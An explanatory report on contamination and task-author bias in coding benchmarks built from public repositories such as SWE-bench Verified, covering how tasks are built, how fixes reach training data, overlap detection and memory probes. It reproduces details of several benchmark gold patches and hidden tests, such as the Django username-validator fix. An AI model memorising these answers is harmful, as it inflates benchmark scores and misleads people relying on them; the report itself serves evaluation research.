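# Benchmark contamination and task-author bias in evaluations built on public repositories

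## What a repository benchmark measures and how its score can mislead

A repository benchmark is a standard set of programming tasks that researchers take from real software projects and use to compare AI systems. A repository is a project's code together with its recorded history of changes. Many repositories are public, so anyone can read the code, report a problem or request a feature (an issue), or propose a change for review (a pull request). Maintainers, the people who look after the project, decide which changes to accept. The systems being tested are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and code that usually include public repositories.

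A repository benchmark's score is normally the percentage of tasks that a system completes. The score can be off because the model's training data included the code, or even the answer, or because the task authors built their own names, categories and conventions into the tasks. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, counted 291 benchmarks, released before June 2025, for language models in software engineering. SWE-bench is one of the most popular.

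### From bug report to graded task

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped candidates that would not install or run or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. They chose popular projects because these tend to have better maintenance, clearer rules for contributors and more thorough tests, but such projects are also the most likely to be in a model's training data.

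For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The model has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. It does not see the tests that grade its work or the gold patch, the human-written change that the benchmark treats as the reference solution. The average gold patch changes about 33 lines in one or two files.

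One Django task, django__django-11099, is small enough to follow from beginning to end. Django checked usernames against the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, a pattern meant to match only strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported that in Python the final `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of a string, so Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter markers `\A` and `\Z`.

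A reviewer remarked that the tests in a contributor's pull request did not cover a line break at the start of the username. The contributor found that `^` already rejected that case, put `^` back and kept only the `\Z`. The gold patch therefore changes two lines, one in the validator for ASCII usernames and one in the validator for Unicode usernames. Both lines appear in the source code that Django later published.

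SWE-bench grades a patch by running tests. In a later copy of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, two tests give each validator a list of valid and invalid usernames, including an invalid one that ends in a line break. The old pattern accepts that name, so the tests fail. With `\Z` in place, the validator rejects it and the tests pass. SWE-bench calls these fail-to-pass tests. It also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, to catch patches that break something else. A model resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. A patch with Grosse's own `\A` and `\Z` would also pass, although it differs from the gold patch, because these tests check only how the validators behave.

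Other tasks were less fair. In scikit-learn-14520, a user reported that the library ignored an option called `copy` and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that contributors settled on in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such cases. They had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3 percent. From the remainder they selected 500 tasks, still from the same 12 repositories, and named the set SWE-bench Verified.

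### Questions about a codebase

In some repository benchmarks, the model explores the code and answers a question in prose, and there are no tests to run. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. Before a test, pytest can set up resources such as a temporary database, and afterwards it runs clean-up functions called finalizers. The question is what pytest does when finalizers fail and how it combines several errors into one report.

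The item also contains a list of relevant files, a rubric of points that a good answer should cover, and a gold answer. According to the gold answer, pytest runs all the finalizers even if some fail, starting with the one added last, and wraps multiple errors in a single group. A second language model judges the answer, awarding zero to five points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. The score is the total divided by 15, so an answer with 4, 3 and 5 points earns 12/15, or 0.80.

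How a question was produced matters here as much as how its answer is graded. Zhang and colleagues had a language model explore the code, write the gold answer, and then derive a question from it. The model therefore had the answer and the names of the functions involved when it wrote the question. One of their questions is about the role of `_normalize_path` in the data library xarray. By Python convention, the leading underscore marks an internal function, which ordinary users of the library have no reason to know about.

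*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its 500 questions from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a repository, where users asked them before anyone had supplied an answer. For 225 of the items, a language model added outside material, such as linked pages, to the question or answer, so the wording is not always entirely the users' own.

### Contamination, familiarity, author bias and plain error

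Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks, answers or close copies of them in training data. The username task is a clear case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, reproduced the new pattern and the exact lines of the change. Question-and-answer items are also vulnerable to contamination. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) describes models that answered questions about repositories by repeating accepted answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow almost word for word.

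Repository familiarity is broader and includes any knowledge of a project gained in training, whether or not the training data held the benchmark's own tasks. A model that has read Django's code and manual may know which file holds the username validators before it opens the repository. Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this with a closed-book condition, in which the model gets the question but no access to the repository. Four models averaged 0.50 on 528 questions in that condition, and 0.857 when they could read the code. The 0.50 reflects more than familiarity, because models can also earn points through general programming knowledge, good guesses, and answers that merely sound specific.

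Task-author bias is a shift in scores caused by the vocabulary, assumptions or preferences that authors bring to their tasks. It does not depend on training data. For example, a question that contains the name `_normalize_path` is easier to answer by text search, even for a model that was not trained on xarray's code.

All three can occur even when every test works correctly. An ordinary test error gives the wrong result for a particular solution. A correct patch may fail because the tests do not run properly on that machine, or a faulty patch may pass because no test covers the fault. When a contaminated model passes the username task, the result is right because the patch works. The mistake would be to conclude that the model could have found the patch unaided.

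The scikit-learn task has a test error that also carries task-author bias. Its hidden test is overly strict, meaning that it requires details the task never stated and so rejects correct solutions. The missing detail is the project's own choice of words, so a model that saw the wording in training could pass where a better programmer would fail.

### The target population

People usually use a model's score on 500 old bugs to estimate how it would perform on a target population, meaning the repositories, users and tasks to which they intend to apply the result. Whether familiarity counts as a skill or a distortion depends on which target population they choose.

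Suppose a company wants an assistant for developers who contribute to Django. A model that already knows how Django is organised will find the right file sooner, both in the benchmark and when fixing new bugs. That familiarity is a real skill, and a score that excluded it would be too low for this use. If the company instead wants the assistant for its own payroll software, which no outsider has seen, the model has to learn how the code is organised by reading it, and the part of its score that came from knowing Django will not carry over.

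Contamination is a problem for both purposes. The username bug has already been fixed, and being able to reproduce that fix doesn't help a model fix a different Django bug.

For SWE-bench Verified, the pressing concern is whether the score carries over to private code. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and over 80 percent come from five repositories. They note that most software engineers work on closed-source code that models will not know. Drawing so many tasks from a few projects also makes the score statistically less certain than 500 unrelated tasks would, because models tend to solve or fail tasks from the same project together.

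### How much exposure adds to a score

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let p be the success rate that a model would reach without any exposure to the tasks. Let c be the share of tasks to which training exposed it, and let d be the average amount by which exposure raises its success rate on those tasks. The expected score is

(1 − c) × p + c × (p + d) = p + c × d

so exposure inflates the score by c times d.

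With c = 0.6 and d = 0.10, the inflation is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the model was exposed to 300 and passes 30 that it would otherwise have failed, which raises a score of 50 percent to 56 percent. That is a large difference at the top of a ranking. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by the same amount, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, in the six months before February 2026.

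The quantity d compares results on the same tasks with and without exposure. It can be mistaken for the gap between exposed and unexposed tasks, but those may differ in difficulty for other reasons. The size of d is also limited by how many of the exposed tasks the model would solve without exposure. If it would solve 95 percent of them anyway, exposure can add at most five percentage points to its score on those tasks.

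Exposure can also be partial. A model might have seen the full patch for 20 percent of the tasks, raising its score on those by 0.20, and only some discussion of another 40 percent, raising its score on those by 0.05. Its overall score then rises by (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.06, which is again 6 points.

Real values of c may well be this large. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, showed models SWE-bench Verified issues piece by piece, without the code, while human experts checked whether the models produced details that the prompt had not yet supplied. Every model did so on more than 65 percent of the tasks, and recalled the patch or the tests themselves on more than 18 percent. In a separate experiment, they changed names, layout and wording in the repositories without changing the programs' behaviour, and success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points.

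If the disguise had removed the benefit of exposure and nothing else, a c of 0.65 would put d between about 9 and 22 points. This is a rough estimate because a disguise also removes general familiarity with the project, and a model may still recognise a disguised task.

Inflation cancels out in a comparison of two models only if it is equal for both. If a second model has c = 0.2 and d = 0.05, its score is too high by one point, while the first model's is too high by six. If the two are equally capable, the first appears to lead by five points.

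### How task authors can move a score

Task-author bias has no fixed direction, but it often favours one system over another. Suppose one system searches the code for words in the question, and another works from a description of what the code does. The text-search system answers 90 percent of questions that name the relevant function and 40 percent of those that only describe it. The description-based system answers 70 percent of the first kind and 60 percent of the second.

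In a hypothetical example, task authors name the function in 80 percent of their questions, and text search scores 80 percent to the other system's 68. If real users name it in only 20 percent of theirs, text search scores 50 percent and the other system 62. The ranking reverses only because the questions are worded differently.

In other cases the bias lowers every score. No model can be expected to guess the exact warning in the scikit-learn task, so nearly all of them are marked as failing it. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o with the best of several supporting programs solved 16 percent of the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Part of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but success also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which would be expected if the review had removed nearly impossible tasks.

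Tests that require details the issue does not clearly specify generally lower scores, but this task-author effect can favor a model that remembers the project's later history. The tests for the task django__django-14725, for example, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the task and noted in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

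### Decisions that use these scores

Developers routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when announcing leading models until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same. A company that relies on an inflated score may deploy a model on private code and get worse results than it expected.

OpenAI has also used SWE-bench scores in safety assessments. Under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities, SWE-bench was one of several tests used to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for acting autonomously. For that purpose, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because a model could reach the level without anyone noticing. OpenAI concluded in 2024 that scores on the original SWE-bench were too low, so it commissioned the review that produced SWE-bench Verified.

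## How public code and benchmark tasks enter training data

Most language model developers do not disclose their training data, so the clearest evidence of how public code reaches a model comes from open projects that document what they collected. One example is The Stack v2, a source code dataset that the research collaboration BigCode released in 2024 and used to train its StarCoder2 models. Public code can reach a model by several routes, and the same bug fix often does so by more than one.

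### Snapshots that already contain the fix

To build The Stack v2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024) started with Software Heritage, a non-profit archive whose crawlers copy public code from hosting sites such as GitHub. The archive stores each project's full development history (*Source Code Archiving to the Rescue of Reproducible Deployment*, 2024), but they kept only the latest commit, or saved state, of each GitHub repository's main branch. They took this from the most recently crawled version of the repository in the archive's records of 6 September 2023. They then removed files with restrictive licences, automatically generated files and near-duplicates.

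A snapshot without the commit history still contains old bug fixes, because a fix stays in the code until someone rewrites or deletes those lines. For example, a snapshot taken years after Django corrected its username pattern contains the corrected version with `\Z` but not the faulty one with `$`. The tests added with a fix usually stay in the repository too, so the same snapshot can contain both the solution and the hidden tests.

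A snapshot misses a fix only if maintainers merged it after the crawl or had already removed it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, note that most of the fixes in the benchmarks they studied date from before 2023, while nearly all leading models except GPT-4 have training cutoffs in 2024 or later. Model developers also have reason to use recent snapshots, because models trained on old code tend to suggest functions that no longer exist.

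Removing near-duplicates often helps keep the fix in the training data. When several repositories contained almost the same file, Lozhkov and colleagues preferred the copy from the repository with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks. For a Django file, the preferred copy would normally be Django's own current version.

The arrangement of StarCoder2's training data also encouraged familiarity with repositories. Each training example was a whole repository with its files in random order, and half the time it included the repository's name and every file's path. The largest StarCoder2 model went through the data about four and a half times, so it could learn a project's layout even if a particular fix had since disappeared.

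The next version of the collection, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, also takes each repository at the latest commit of its default branch. It covers 224 million repositories. The crawl's cutoff was 7 August 2025, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, so it adds almost two years of fixes.

### Forks and copied code

A fork is a copy of a repository under another account. Developers also paste files from one project into another, or store an entire outside library in their own repository. These copies can preserve a fix after the original project has rewritten the code around it.

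Copies are common enough that the documentation of the first version of The Stack, *the stack dedup*, warns that near-duplicates may end up in both parts when users split the data for training and testing. The full edition of The Stack v3 keeps near-duplicates and lists every repository containing a given file, so a researcher can find where else a fix appears. Its crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars.

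Copying also means that a repository's code can be older than the repository itself. Wu and colleagues selected repositories created after September 2023 because a model trained on The Stack v2 could not have seen them. But some contained older code. One was a business application built on existing template code for Spring, a Java framework.

### Issues, pull requests and release notes

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues also collected GitHub issues, mostly those with at least two participants, and pull requests that reviewers had approved or merged. They formatted each pull request as a title and description, the affected code before the change, the change itself, and the review comments. The result is close to a complete SWE-bench task with its gold patch, and the comments may include details that the task leaves out, such as the warning text in the scikit-learn example.

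However, they kept only a sample of the pull requests. From a repository with more than 1,000 suitable ones, they kept about 100, so in a project with 5,000, each had a 2 percent chance of inclusion. A given fix in a large project was therefore far more likely to enter the collection as part of the current code than as a pull request.

Release notes are shorter but can reveal just as much, because they state what changed and in which version. Lozhkov and colleagues gathered documentation for popular libraries from package websites and from Read the Docs, a hosting service for manuals, but did not check it for benchmark content. GPT-5.2 probably learned about Django's `edit_only` parameter by a similar route, since OpenAI found that the model's reasoning drew on information from the release notes.

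### Copies and discussion of the benchmark

Benchmark authors usually publish their tasks so that others can run them. The web page for *SWE rebench V2*, a large set of programming tasks, shows the issue text, the human-written patch and the tests side by side in readable form. A crawler that collects this page gets the problem and its solution together, which a snapshot of the project would not provide.

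*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with training data and found that one of the main causes of high overlap was training data that directly included benchmark files. Articles about a benchmark can also cause overlap. OpenAI's article on contamination in SWE-bench Verified prints three gold patches next to their task identifiers, and *BenchChecker* prints another.

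Developers can filter out known benchmark text. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files containing solutions or problem descriptions from several older tests, such as HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. SWE-bench was not on their list, and SWE-bench Verified did not appear until eleven months after the September 2023 snapshot, which already contained its answers. Filtering is also hard for repository tasks, because removing every file that contains a solution would remove much of the projects' current source code.

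### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a language model has written, often by rewriting or extending existing text and code. A benchmark task can reappear in it with new wording or a slightly different requirement. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) compared three benchmarks with three sets of coding exercises used to train models after their initial training. The overlap was hardest to classify in Evol-CodeAlpaca, where a model had rewritten the instructions to make them more varied.

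For repository tasks, the synthetic data often consists of trajectories, which are records of a model's attempts at a task, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and the edits it made. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) describes CoderForge-Preview, a dataset with 258,000 trajectories for about 51,000 tasks from 1,655 repositories. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced them, with up to eight attempts per task and up to 100 steps in each. *Nemotron-SFT-SWE-v3*, a training set from NVIDIA, also contains trajectories, and its stated purpose is to improve models on "SWE-Bench style tasks".

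Training a model on another model's successful trajectories exposes it to worked solutions and to whatever parts of the repository the other model opened. It can also pass on contamination. If the other model had memorised a fix, the model being trained can learn that fix from the trajectories even if its developers excluded the original pull request.

### Training environments

A training environment for a coding model is a repository set up so that the model can edit the code and run the tests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes attempts like the ones that pass more likely. Developers build many of these environments with the same procedure used to build SWE-bench.

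The same teams sometimes build both the training tasks and the benchmark. Nebius, a cloud computing company, runs SWE-rebench, a benchmark it regularly updates with recent tasks. *SWE-rebench dataset* (Badertdinov), also from Nebius, presents more than 21,000 tasks for coding agents. The company has also released 6,411 pairs of issues and pull requests, along with a set of trajectories. CoderForge-Preview takes 9,764 of its tasks from SWE-rebench.

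Nebius describes the benchmark as decontaminated, and its release of training tasks does not mean that it tests models on those same tasks. But even when the exact test tasks are excluded from training, a model may have trained on different bugs from the same project, which makes it more familiar with the repository, or on thousands of tasks with the same format and style of test.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a solution that never appeared in its training text. The model finds a patch by trial and error, and the tests confirm it. Searching the pretraining text would not reveal this exposure, so a researcher would need the list of reinforcement learning tasks.

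### How researchers search for overlap

A simple method is to look for identical sequences of words. To compare large collections, researchers often break each file into short overlapping sequences and calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences that two files share divided by the number of distinct sequences in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

MinHash estimates how similar two files are from a short fingerprint of each. *LessLeak-Bench* used it, as did Lozhkov and colleagues, who compared sequences of five tokens (words or symbols) and treated files with a similarity of at least 0.7 as near-duplicates.

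Comparing files by the token sequences they share works well for finding copied files but poorly for small fixes. Suppose a file contains 1,000 distinct five-token sequences and a fix replaces two separate tokens. At most ten sequences change, so the old and new versions share 990 out of 1,010, for a similarity of 0.98. The method classes them as duplicates and doesn't show which one contains the fix. Searching for the patch alone can miss a file that contains the whole answer. If the patch has 20 sequences and all of them appear in the file, the similarity is only 20/1,000, or 0.02.

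Clone detection compares the structure of programs, so it can find copied code even after someone has renamed the variables. It misses solutions that do the same job in different ways. It also can't match two task descriptions when there is no code to compare.

An example from Di and colleagues shows how both methods can fail. The benchmark task is "Given a list of integers, return the maximum element", and the training task is "Write a function that finds the largest number in an array". Both tasks pose the same problem, but the only words they share are "a" and "the". Their solutions may also look different, since one might call Python's built-in `max` function while another sorts the list and takes the last item.

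Di and colleagues call this pair *functionally identical*. If the training task also asked for the position of the largest number, the pair would be *nearly identical*. Tasks that have different goals but depend on the same method have *shared logic*, and the remaining pairs are *unrelated*.

TRACER, a search method, uses a language model to rewrite all the task descriptions in a standard format. It then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares these lists. It treats very similar pairs as functionally identical and very dissimilar pairs as unrelated, and uses a language model to judge those in between. Finally, it drops tasks so basic that they appear in every textbook, probably including the one about the largest number.

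Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 pairs they labelled by hand, 265 of which were related in some way. TRACER found 91 percent of the related pairs, compared with 58 percent for a word-matching method and 57 percent for one that combined text matching with program similarity. An earlier method that asked a language model to judge each pair made no false matches but found only 17 percent.

These figures do not show how common contamination is, because the researchers chose pairs that already had some similarity. Almost half of the related pairs shared only their logic. Training is supposed to teach a model to apply a method from one exercise to another, so counting those pairs as contamination is debatable.

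TRACER is also limited on repository benchmarks. It compares task descriptions, and Di and colleagues tested it on short, self-contained exercises. A repository snapshot contains the repaired code but no description of the bug, so TRACER has nothing to match with the issue.

Checking the project's history is a more direct way to find out whether a snapshot contains a fix. According to its documentation, *The Stack v2* records the repository, branch, commit and crawl date for each file. A researcher can use these to see whether the snapshot was later than the fix, then open the file to check that the corrected code is still there.

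### How much of six benchmarks is in The Stack v2

Wu and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for the repositories and fixes behind six bug-fixing benchmarks. The dataset contained all 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9 percent of the fixes, or roughly 395 of the 500.

| Benchmark | Language | Repositories | Tasks | Repositories in The Stack v2 | Fixes in The Stack v2 | Fixes found only in older copies |
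|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 12 | 500 | 100.0% | 78.9% | 3.2% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 17 | 500 | 100.0% | 67.0% | 3.3% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 34 | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% | 3.5% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 9 | 128 | 100.0% | 62.4% | 10.8% |
| Defects4J | Java | 17 | 835 | 100.0% | 71.8% | 10.2% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 171 | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% | 11.6% |

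The last column gives the share of tasks whose fix was missing from the project's own latest snapshot but present elsewhere in the collection. Wu and colleagues attribute these cases to forks and other copies, which they say are more common in Java than in Python.

Some fixes remain in the code but are hard to recognise. In one Defects4J task, the fix added a check for unsafe data types to a Java library. Developers later moved the check into a separate class and left only a call to it in the original file. Someone looking for the original lines there would conclude that the fix had been removed.

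The table shows that the answers were available in a large public collection, but not that a particular closed model was trained on them. The model's developer may have used a different crawl, or excluded some repositories because of their licences. A model may also have been trained on a fix that is missing from The Stack v2, since the fix may be in a newer crawl, a forum post or a set of trajectories.

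A model that trained on a fix may not have remembered it or benefited from it. In the earlier formula, c times d, the overlap figure is at best an estimate of c, the share of exposed tasks. If c is 0.789 and exposure raises the success rate on those tasks (d) by 2 percentage points, the overall score rises by about 1.6 points. If d is 15 points, the overall score rises by almost 12. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart by searching the training data, so they also have to test the models.

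## Asking models to reproduce code they should not know

In a memory probe, a researcher withholds the code, the list of files or most of the issue, and checks whether the model still supplies a detail that it could not work out from the prompt. For Django's username fix, someone who had read only Grosse's report would probably write `\A` and `\Z`, but Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identifier, produced the gold patch's `^` and `\Z`.

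A hit is stronger evidence of exposure when a model is less likely to produce the same detail without it. Suppose there is an even chance that a model saw a task in training. Models that have seen the task reproduce the detail 40 percent of the time, and other models guess it 2 percent of the time. After a hit, the probability of exposure is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or 95 percent. After a miss, it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or 38 percent, so a miss is much weaker evidence than a hit. If other models could guess the detail 30 percent of the time, a hit would raise the probability only to 57 percent. Researchers rarely know the guessing rate, so they estimate it from tasks that the model is less likely to have seen.

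### Naming the faulty file

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code or file names, and asked them to name a file that needed changing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76 percent of its answers correct.

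The table compares this with five other sets of tasks. Each average covers all ten models and is calculated from the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement.

| Tasks | Number | Range | Average | Average without path hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
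| Newer tasks from SWE-bench's repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Tasks from seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| RefactorBench (Python) | 39 | 17–51% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| C# tasks | 75 | 20–36% | 25.1% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result outside SWE-bench's repositories as 53 percent, but its chart shows 55 percent for o3 and 56 percent for Claude 4 Opus. RefactorBench is a poor comparison because its repositories are larger and its instructions average 15 tokens, while SWE-bench Verified issues average 451.

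Hints in the issue text do not explain the gap. A path or import statement appears in about 27 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues and about 26 percent of issues from the seven other repositories. Removing these issues widens the gap between the two sets from 17 to 21 points. This filter misses subtler clues, though. The title of the username issue mentions `UsernameValidator`, which could lead a model familiar with Django to `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` without any memory of the task.

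The fame of SWE-bench's repositories is not a good explanation either. The seven other projects include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are also widely used. If the models knew SWE-bench's 12 repositories better, they should have done better on newer tasks from those repositories than on tasks from the other seven, but the averages were almost identical, at 50.0 and 50.4 percent.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and also perform better on SWE-bench's repositories in general. These averages support only the first claim, and only if the newer tasks are about as hard as the old ones. The newer tasks may be harder, for example because files have moved since the models were trained.

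They also argue that the models remember the Verified subset especially well, since accuracy was lower on other SWE-bench tasks. The average difference is only 3.5 points, or 1.7 without path hints, and chance alone could easily produce that in a sample of 200 tasks. Task selection could also contribute to the difference, since reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions.

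### What a list of files changes

*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but added a list of the repository's files in one condition. It compared SWE-bench Verified with 500 issues from five popular Python projects in BeetleBox, another bug dataset, and with SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file.

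| Tasks | Issue only | Issue and file list |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |

With the file list, the model did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, so the January issues were not especially hard to locate once it could see the file names. Its advantage on SWE-bench Verified came largely from already knowing the paths. It could have learned them from the benchmark's tasks or just from the repositories' code, so the experiment does not separate contamination from familiarity with the code.

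Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasise a larger gap, which appears when an answer must include every file in the gold patch. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 included every file for 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 12 percent of BeetleBox tasks. But this measure favours benchmarks whose patches change few files. At least three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified's gold patches change a single file, according to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents on long series of changes.

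### Reproducing the fixed function

A whole function is much harder to guess than a file path. Liang and colleagues asked eight of their models to write complete versions of the functions that the gold patch changes. They gave each model the issue, the names of the functions and the file with those functions removed, but not the functions' parameters or documentation, or any other file. The score is the share of five-token sequences in the model's answer that also appear in the fixed function.

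Claude 4 Opus scored highest, with 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 28.7 percent on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2 percent on newer tasks from the same repositories and 13.9 percent on the seven other popular repositories. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 3.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, although it had named the right file for 68 percent of those tasks, so a model can evidently identify the right file without being able to reproduce the code.

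A high overlap does not prove that the model remembers the fix, because a fix often leaves most of the function as it was. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with the faulty version as well:

Δ = overlap with the fixed version − overlap with the faulty version

For Claude 4 Opus, Δ was +6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and −2.0 on newer tasks from the same repositories. Six of the eight models had a negative Δ on the newer tasks. A model that worked out the fix from the issue should lean towards the fixed version on new tasks too. The change in sign suggests that the models had learned the old function and, on SWE-bench Verified, often the fixed version as well. This is better evidence of contamination than the file test, although the differences are only a few points.

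They also gave models the code that comes before each change, without the issue text, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one changed block in 31.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. They ran this test only on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no comparison set for estimating how many matches were lucky guesses. Some probably were, because the median gold patch adds only four lines.

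### OpenAI's automated questioner

In its February 2026 probe, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal them. GPT-5 could change the instructions and the question, and write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, and GPT-5 used the result to plan its next question.

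A questioner that knows the answer may give it away, so when the first judge found strong evidence of contamination, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

One task concerns a Django login function that queried the database even when it had no username. GPT-5 gave the task's identifier and part of the issue's title. GPT-5.2 named the right file, class and method, and wrote the gold patch's new condition, which ends the login attempt early if either the username or the password is missing.

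OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in a different place. The gold patch checks whether the username arrived under another field name, such as an email address, before testing whether it is missing. GPT-5.2 tested first, so its version would reject some valid logins. It recalled the right lines but would still have needed to read the code to place them correctly.

The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence that the model had seen a solution. The model quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from the astronomy library Astropy, but the gold patch removes those lines. The model could have learned them from a copy of the project that predates the fix, and it would have seen them during the benchmark task anyway.

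OpenAI reports that, for some tasks, each model could reproduce the gold patch or specific details of the problem statement. It published one transcript for each model, but no overall rate and no results for tasks too recent to be in the training data. So readers cannot tell how many of the 500 tasks produced strong hits, or how many hits 15 turns of questioning would produce by chance.

Chen and colleagues' figure of more than 65 percent includes answers that only named an affected file or symbol, which a model might know from general familiarity. Their figure of 18 percent for recalled patches or tests is more informative about contamination.

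OpenAI also ran its probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and found fewer and milder cases. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. This may be partly because the patches are longer. The median gold patch changes 94 lines in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7 in SWE-bench Verified.

### Token probabilities

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Training makes a text more probable, so a text that the model has seen should usually have a lower loss, which is the average surprise per token:

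L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Some code is easy to predict even when it is new. To correct for this, some methods compare the loss with how well the text compresses or with another model's loss. Another method, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens.

Wu and colleagues tested the plain loss and these three variants on models whose training data they could check. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated task gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For StarCoder on SWE-bench Verified, the four methods scored between 0.49 and 0.54. At one setting, the plain loss flagged 92 percent of the contaminated tasks but also 87 percent of the clean ones.

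For example, one of the patches corrects a line in Astropy by replacing the number `1` with the variable `right`, and the methods give almost the same score to the code before and after. If the surrounding passage is 100 tokens long and training on the fix raises the log probability of the new token by 2, the average log probability per token changes by only 0.02. Unrelated passages can differ by far more just because some code is more predictable. A model may also have seen the whole passage except for the fix, which would make both versions look familiar.

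Membership inference is difficult even for ordinary text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that it barely beat guessing in most settings. The paper attributes this to very large training sets that models pass through only a few times, and to the fuzzy boundary between texts that were in the data and texts that merely resemble them. A more powerful method trains many additional models for comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to models with up to a billion parameters, but AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

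In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when researchers test several documents together. Token probabilities may therefore be more useful for judging a whole benchmark than for sorting its tasks into seen and unseen. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) used them this way, along with other measures, and found strong signs that an older model, codegen-multi, had memorised the Java benchmark Defects4J, but only limited signs of leakage for Llama 3.1.

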